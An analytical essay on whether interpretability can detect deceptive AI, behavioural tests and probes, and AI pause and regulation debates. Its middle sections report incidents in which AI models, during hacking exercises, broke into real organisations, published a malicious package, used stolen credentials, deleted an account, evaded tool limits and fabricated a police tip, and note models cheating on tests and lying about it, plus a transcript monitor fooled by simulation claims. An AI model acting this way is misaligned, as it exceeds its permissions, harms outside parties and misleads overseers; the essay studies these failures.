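Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in May 2025. By then, Anthropic's researchers had changed a model's answer from one state capital to another by swapping the features for the states. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples show how often researchers have mistaken an appealing picture for an explanation, which is a good reason to require experiments that intervene in the model.

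The comparison with weather is limited because forecasters learn which methods work by checking thousands of predictions, while developers would have very few examples of a rare and catastrophic deception to learn from. Unlike the atmosphere, a model might also adjust its behavior in ways that mislead the people studying it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to look inside models. They recommended representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that it had made models more honest and more resistant to attack. They pointed out that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the MRI comparison Amodei favours may suit their approach better than his. If they are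 right, developers could detect and suppress dishonesty without being able to explain how the model produces it.

### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he objected that this view rested on an "isolated demand for rigor", because its supporters noticed every flaw in behavioural testing but did not hold interpretability to the same standard.

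It is very hard to prove that something is absent, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. This difficulty is in addition to the problems of superposition and reconstruction error. Nanda suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not expect human researchers to achieve that for superintelligent systems by any method.

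He was more hopeful about behavioural testing than Amodei, because testers don't have to take a model's answers at face value. They can put the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it is not being tested. They can also give it a tempting opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. These tricks lower s, the chance in the earlier calculation that a deceptive model passes.

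Nanda wanted developers to combine imperfect methods, and thought interpretability was useful because it might fail in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models and an internal scan misses 40 percent. If the failures are unrelated, only 8 percent of dangerous models pass both. If the scan misses every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20 percent. Even 8 percent is far above 0.1 percent, which is why Nanda expected better safeguards but not near-certainty.

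One reader replied that very thorough understanding would solve the problem of hidden deception, because researchers who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part. Another answered that the explanations they knew of each addressed only a small part of a model and captured at most about 20 to 50 percent of that part.

A different reply gave more support to Amodei. In experiments, researchers have had some success asking models about their hidden goals, but nobody had put much effort into making those models sound trustworthy. Companies work hard to make their commercial models friendly and reassuring, so those models' internal activity may be a better guide to their aims than what they say. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some behavioural methods would work despite this pressure.

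Nanda later added a note that he had argued against a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made. Amodei had not called interpretability the only way to detect deception, and he wrote in a footnote to his essay that he did not mean it was the only tool for reducing risk. They do disagree about how reliable interpretability can become, though Nanda hedged his view because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve before anyone built a superintelligence.

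On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates one thing, such as whether a request is harmful. A good probe would give developers the independent evidence Amodei wants, but it would explain almost nothing about how the model works.

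Some critics would do without even that. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier essay, considers the many ways interpretability might improve safety and concludes that for most purposes "it is probably better to do it without it", particularly for deception. In 2026 Anthropic tried both kinds of method on the same serious failures.

### The evidence up to January 2026

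Amodei wrote in April 2025 that "truly compelling evidence" of the dangers of autonomous AI did not exist. Experiments had shown that models could lie when researchers guided their training somewhat artificially, and models in real use sometimes cheated on tasks. But nobody had seen dangerous behaviour arise more naturally, or found a general intent to deceive people to gain power. He could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments for such behaviour convincing and with those who found them laughable.

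Amodei attributed the lack of evidence that models are dangerous to their opacity, which kept researchers from catching a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". His explanation is plausible, but the lack of evidence can't itself count as evidence of danger, because researchers would also find none if a model were harmless.

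Some readers in the AI safety community thought Amodei was understating what people already knew. Two recent releases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had become notorious for cheating on tasks and lying to users about it, which these readers considered real-world deception. Part of the disagreement was about what counted as evidence, since a model that rigs a software test and reports success has deceived its user but has not tried to gain power.

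Anthropic's alignment researchers say the company has also found leading models deceiving people and taking harmful actions in laboratory scenarios. Even so, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that the models the company had deployed by that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

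Amodei returned to autonomy in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the section "I'm sorry, Dave", he argued that dangerous behaviour arising from training was a real possibility but not inevitable. He now presented interpretability, the main subject of his 2025 essay, as one of several defences, along with training models on a written set of values, monitoring them, and laws that require companies to be open about risks. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

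Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticised the essay and presented training on values as Amodei's solution to the problem of autonomy. On January 21, Anthropic had published the 84-page constitution for Claude that it uses in this training. A developer can train a model on such a document without knowing how the parameters will store it. In Amodei's earlier comparison, though, the constitution would belong to the training set, and he still needed a test of whether the model had really adopted its values.

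### Tests that reached real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic at first treated its cases as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was a simulation, so the company thought they had attacked real targets by mistake.

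On September 9, Anthropic described a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Amodei had warned about this same mistake in his remark about terrorists.

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal for such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

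| Model | What it did | What changed its behaviour in later experiments | What interpretability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | A plain statement that the system was real | Weak signs of unspoken doubt |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real, or permission to give up | Weak signs of rationalisation |
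| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting an account | A notice that it had no permission | None reported |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine and read personal information after it tried and failed to abandon the task | Not yet tested | None reported |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. The model needed an email account to publish its package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It spent much of the exercise getting one, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number in the process. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for threats.

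Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed individual pieces of that evidence to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers then returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changed the evidence in front of it, and let it continue. Signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs either way. As long as some doubt remained, then, what the model wrote about whether the internet was real had little to do with what it did next. When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet,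 the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise came at the end of its input, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A developer who tested only with the reminder at the end would have thought the model easy to control.

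Similar experiments on Opus 4.7 identified a different problem. The model treated the company as real but also as part of the exercise. When the researchers added evidence that the business was genuine, the share of runs in which the model continued to access the site fell only from about 69 percent to 67 percent. A banner saying that the model had no permission reduced the share to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic could therefore identify which assumption mattered without reading the model's internal activity.

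### What looking inside added

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity using two methods. The first translates the activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the second measures how closely it resembles what usually comes before a particular word. The second method found signs of words such as "perhaps" in 11.6 percent of positions where the model was calling its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. The first method's paragraphs suggested that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly called them a simulation.

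These results suggest that the model may have had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own, partly because the method that generates the paragraphs can produce made-up details. Some paragraphs described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That phrase could reveal a hidden motive, or it could just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

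The behavioural evidence supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 admitted the possibility of real harm 13 percent of the time when the researchers asked normally, and 27 percent when they framed the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The September investigation therefore gives only modest support to Amodei's case for interpretability. The company had full access to its model's internals and several months of experience with newer tools, but it learned most by changing the model's surroundings and observing the results.

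It also shows that relying on a model's written reasoning is dangerous. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation made them look acceptable. When the researchers hid the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. In the incident with the internal research model, however, the monitor would probably have failed without the written reasoning, because that was where the model acknowledged the harm.

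### Better control without a known cause

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. This supports Amodei's claim that developers can't predict how an opaque model will fail. It gives less support to his remedy, interpretability, since Anthropic had also been using it to examine its models before release.

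The company did not find a single root cause afterwards. It suspected that models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations. It also found that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes carried out a simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

Still, Anthropic reduced the behaviour. Some of its training exercises are impossible by design and reward a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers trained a version of the model on more exercises of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared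 with 4.1 for the released version.

Newer models also did better in simulated versions of the original exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

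In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks it is in a test has a reason to attack. If it treats the real world as a test, its good behaviour in situations it accepts as real offers little protection. This is the reverse of what researchers had mainly feared, which was that a model would behave well when it suspected a test and badly when it did not.

A single good outcome can be weak evidence of how a model will usually behave. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when the researchers reran the episode from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions depended heavily on what it had already done, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic did not know which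 was more likely.

### How much the incidents prove

The 2026 incidents are better evidence of dangerous autonomy than anything Amodei had in April 2025. Nobody had trained these models to attack outsiders, but they attacked real systems for hours. However, they did not show a general intent to deceive in order to gain power, which he had also described. Anthropic found that the models kept working on their assigned tasks and did not hide their actions, coordinate with other copies or pursue wider goals. The company found four incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, though its first search had missed one of them.

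They were also failures of ordinary security. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated from the internet. The filters on its commercial models would have blocked the three cases it studied closely, and so would new monitors that halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment. Isolation and filters would have controlled these models without anyone understanding them better.

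Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a configuration error can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Companies will be able to isolate agents less often as they connect them to email, websites and payment systems.

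Most of what the public knows about the September cases comes from Anthropic, which built the models and also investigated them. The company agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

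IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, which is impossible for a language model. The tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, though it shows no sign of a plan to gain power. Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access during testing, which it could do without knowing why Claude had made up the sighting.

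## Pausing, company safety policies and regulation

A developer that cannot tell whether its models are safe could stop building stronger ones until it can. Amodei took this idea seriously in 2024, but he doubted that anyone could sustain a long pause. He put more hope in rules that require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic would follow such rules first, and governments would later make every company follow them.

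### One year or ten

In the April 2024 interview reproduced as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei said a company might have to stop development for a while if it reached a dangerous level of capability without understanding what was going on inside its model. He told Klein that stopping for a year in 2027 was "probably feasible". Stopping for ten years would be "really hard", he said, because developers in other countries would build the models anyway, people would break the law, and "the economic pressure will be immense".

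The pause was meant to give interpretability research time to advance, but a year may not be enough. In April 2025, Amodei forecast that reliable diagnosis of advanced models would arrive between 2030 and 2035. A pause from 2027 until then would last three to eight years, much closer to the length he thought would be very hard to achieve than to the one he thought feasible. A shorter pause could still help, since he also believed that every advance in interpretability improves the odds of a good outcome.

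By the time he wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei was more doubtful about slowing down at all. He wrote in a footnote that he was sceptical of any slowdown, even among companies in democracies, because AI was worth so much money, and that fighting the market head-on felt like "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous AI emerged.

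He had similarly told Klein that a broad warning about an exponential curve would not persuade a trillion-dollar company or a general to hold back, but proof that a model could help someone create a biological weapon might. Klein replied that governments had made industry do what they wanted only in emergencies such as world wars and the coronavirus pandemic, which killed millions. Amodei hoped people would "learn bloodlessly", from a convincing demonstration of danger before anyone was hurt.

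Amodei later gave figures that help test his argument about other countries. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which he wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese would catch up by the end of that year. So even the one-year stop would probably need China's agreement, unless Americans were willing to lose their lead.

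This calculation may exaggerate the problem. If Chinese developers improve partly by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, a stop in the United States would slow them too. The calculation also depends on the assumption that falling behind is the worst outcome. Someone who thinks nobody can yet control a much stronger model might prefer to be the second to build one.

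### The slowdown of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the slowdown he had considered nearly impossible 17 months earlier. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

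He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He wrote that trying to solve their alignment problems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That is a fair point about research on deceptive agents, since there were none to study, but it is less convincing for interpretability. When Amodei spoke to Klein in 2024, researchers were still trying to understand models that were six months old, so they had plenty to study without better ones. A pause would also have given legislators more time.

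The September plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that it could be verified. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

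In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse. But he asked why the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow.

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also described a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.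 These measures differ because a company can delay training and still sell its finished models.

Anthropic's six-week delay equals 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. It shows that a company can slow down alone for a short time, even less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post. But a company can survive a six-week delay without losing its place, so the delay is weak evidence that it could survive a year-long one. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

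### The threshold for biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was Amodei's answer to the problem of persuading people to hold back. Its if-then rules required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. In its October 2024 post, Anthropic argued that this kept the burden of safety measures in proportion to the risk, since testing would quickly clear models that could not cause a catastrophe.

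The rule on biological weapons is the best one to trace, because Anthropic has carried it out. Amodei told Klein in April 2024 that AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) would apply once a model substantially increased the risk of misuse compared with a Google search. The company was still looking for a numerical threshold, but he suggested that a model might have to account for 20 percent of the total risk of biological attacks, or raise the risk by 20 percent. These tests differ slightly, since a model that raises the risk by 20 percent accounts for about 17 percent of the new total. Either would be hard to apply, because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to know the existing risk.

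Anthropic described the safeguards it was planning in October 2024. It would vary access according to who the user was and what they needed. Automatic classifiers would screen prompts and answers in real time. Other classifiers would search conversations afterwards, with a small model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks and block them.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By February 2026, its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic wrote that it could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but that the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the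 time such trials finish.

The if-then rule led Anthropic to build safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. But the rule did not produce the proof of danger that Amodei had hoped would unite companies and governments. When test results don't rule out danger, a cautious company can act on them, but a rival with money at stake can treat them as permission to continue.

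Anthropic also judges its own compliance. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

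### What became of the promise to pause

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The company has since revised its safety policy eight times.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
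|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Allows six months between tests |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Exempts more kinds of insider threat from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause |
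| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the company's independent trust approve outside reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Keeps the sections and appendices of version 3.0 |

Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite partly by pointing to competitors. It argued that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if rivals were "blazing ahead".

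The company also had a technical reason. It had never fully defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and above, and some of them looked impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research institute, had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable spy agencies and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements and met them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It instead separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to make its safety goals public and to write a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) both have an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

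Every company can argue that its own pause would only help a less careful rival. If they all reason this way, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a slower race. A company's promise to stop even if its rivals did not was valuable because it did not depend on this reasoning. Klein predicted in 2024 that companies would break such promises when more money depended on it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Others questioned whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would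 be strange to read this as excluding cases where rivals did not delay too.

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the new policy's threshold for AI speeding up research so much that AI capabilities improve twice as fast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two of the company's documents. On November 9, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner thought both statements could be true.

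Amodei announced the six-week delay 20 days after that filing and described it as voluntary. Anthropic slowed down even though it no longer promised to, which counts in its favour. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a voluntary delay as they could to a promise, and the executives who ordered the delay can also end it.

### SB 1047 and the eighteen-month window

Amodei never thought that company policies would be enough. The first serious test of what he wanted from the law was California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and remain able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

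In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it to rely less on enforcing precautions in advance and more on holding developers responsible if a catastrophe happened. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

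Anthropic's July position fits poorly with Amodei's warning, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster too large for the company to ever pay for, and no court can reverse a loss of control. Amodei has since put more emphasis on prevention. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which he rejected the view that liability alone was enough and called for regulation as well.

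A month after the veto, on October 31, 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It said it was "positive" about SB 1047 overall, but that the bill had lacked broad enough support. It now wanted a law that would require companies to publish policies like the RSP, along with their test results, and would have both checked for accuracy. The law would also give companies a reason to make the policies strong, since otherwise they could promise very little, and it would be short and narrow. Anthropic preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it saw state laws as a backstop.

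The eighteen months ended on April 30, 2026. By then California had a law in force, New York had passed one and the European Union had begun to apply its own, but Congress had not acted. Anthropic had written in February that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

The post did not explain why governments had eighteen months to act, but the deadline roughly matched Anthropic's 2023 warning that models might pose real cyber and biological risks within two to three years. Claude Mythos Preview confirmed the forecast on cybersecurity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei still expected the serious biological risks to come later. The idea of a closing window was less useful, because governments could still regulate after May 2026. In the June essay, he saw "a unique window of opportunity" to pass stronger laws because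 the public was worried and the evidence had improved.

### Mandatory tests and the claim that AI is "just math"

Three weeks after the October post, Amodei went further. At a conference in San Francisco on November 20, 2024, he said that governments should make safety tests of AI models mandatory, though they would have to be careful about how they did it. Companies had published plans for testing their models, but nobody could make sure they followed them.

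The same day, Amodei dismissed Marc Andreessen's objection that restricting AI means restricting math, replying that a brain is also math. That reply does not address a more practical worry behind the objection. Anyone can copy an algorithm, so a government that tried to control one might end up policing ordinary programmers and their computers.

A law can avoid this by covering only the largest training runs. In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who also have either more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. Nobody reaches 10²⁵ calculations by accident or on a home computer, since a chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 800 years, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month.

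The threshold will become less useful as training methods improve. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could use an eighth of the computing power to train a model as capable as one now at the threshold. Anthropic suggests eventually moving to a threshold based on capabilities. That would cover smaller models that are highly capable, but a regulator would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it.

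### Transparency first, then the power to block

In 2025 Amodei and Anthropic campaigned mainly for transparency laws. The company supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei also publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI regulation when there was no federal law to replace it.

In the June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why he had not asked for more. In 2023 and 2024 he knew that AI might someday help to kill millions of people, but he did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He thought a law written too early might burden companies with useless rules and miss the real risks. He had seen this happen with the RSP, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the effort. A company can rewrite its own policy, but a legislature may take years to correct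 a law. If companies had to disclose their tests and accidents, legislators could later use that evidence to write better rules. In January 2026 he had also criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" in 2023 and 2024.

This account leaves out Amodei's earlier support for mandatory testing. In July 2023 he asked the Senate to require every new model to pass a battery of tests before release, and he called for mandatory testing again in November 2024. Anthropic campaigned for transparency in 2025, but Amodei had previously thought stronger measures were justified.

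Waiting for evidence also has a drawback that Amodei himself described. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. If both are true, a legislature that starts work when the danger is obvious will finish too late. He admitted in June that the first government actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

Amodei's new model for regulation was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

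Anthropic's accompanying framework is weaker than the comparison suggests. A regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can put it into service. Under the framework, an independent evaluator would review a developer's models "regularly", but the developer would not need approval before each release. An agency could act if the developer failed to publish its reports, used an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

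The framework also offers ways to prevent abuse of this power. Legislators could require the agency to go to court, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Such limits make political favouritism less likely, but the agency could then do nothing about a model it considered dangerous if the evaluator disagreed.

A deeper problem is that aviation regulators know much better what to look for than AI regulators would. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing should break and then bend one until it does, and the wing cannot detect the test and change its behaviour. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the science of evaluating models was not good enough to settle whether its own models had crossed its thresholds. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, and a developer would challenge every unfavourable decision. The RSP required safeguards whenever the company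 could not rule out the danger, but an agency that may act only on a finding of significant risk would have to let many uncertain cases through.

In November 2026 Amodei also proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, though a legislature would first need a way to measure the speed. Anthropic had to clarify in April that its own research threshold referred to the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In November it declared the threshold met, based on a forecast. In its October 19 roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

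### Spending a lead

Amodei's other way of gaining time was to slow down China. The most advanced AI needs chips that American companies and their allies control, and he has long wanted the United States to keep them from Chinese developers. In April 2025 he gave a safety reason for this, arguing that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could "spend" on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Without a lead, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at about the same time, with neither willing to risk slowing down.

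By his own figures, the lead in November 2026 was usually no more than 6 to 12 months, which gave less time than he had hoped. He could answer that the controls have been too loose. In June 2026 he called on Congress to tighten them by passing two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. By November he was also asking for a third, on chip security.

It is also hard for any one company to use a national lead to slow down. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic stops for four months, it falls a month behind OpenAI, and the American lead over China shrinks only from nine months to six. To use those six months, the American companies would have to slow down together. Export controls can give them time to do so, but only an agreement or a law would make them slow down.

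The controls may also hinder the global agreement Amodei wants. He is asking the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying China the chips it needs to catch up. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a proposal to slow down was another way to stay ahead. The American government has nevertheless set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

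### The rules in force in December 2026

Very little of what Amodei asked for in June had become American law six months later.

| Place | Main rule for the most powerful models | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order of June 2026 on access to models before release | Voluntary; no act of Congress requires safety tests |
| California | SB 53: publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
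| New York | RAISE Act: similar duties | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315: transparency | Passed in 2026 |
| European Union | AI Act: assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 under the Act's timetable |

The European rules are closest to his proposal. They apply to models above the same 10²⁵ threshold, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which asks for a safety policy much like the RSP. The Commission has been able to punish violations for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will do so.

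The American government has blocked models without a law written for the purpose. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, subject to published tests, limited grounds and protection against arbitrary decisions. The government was already using that power, but no statute provided these safeguards.

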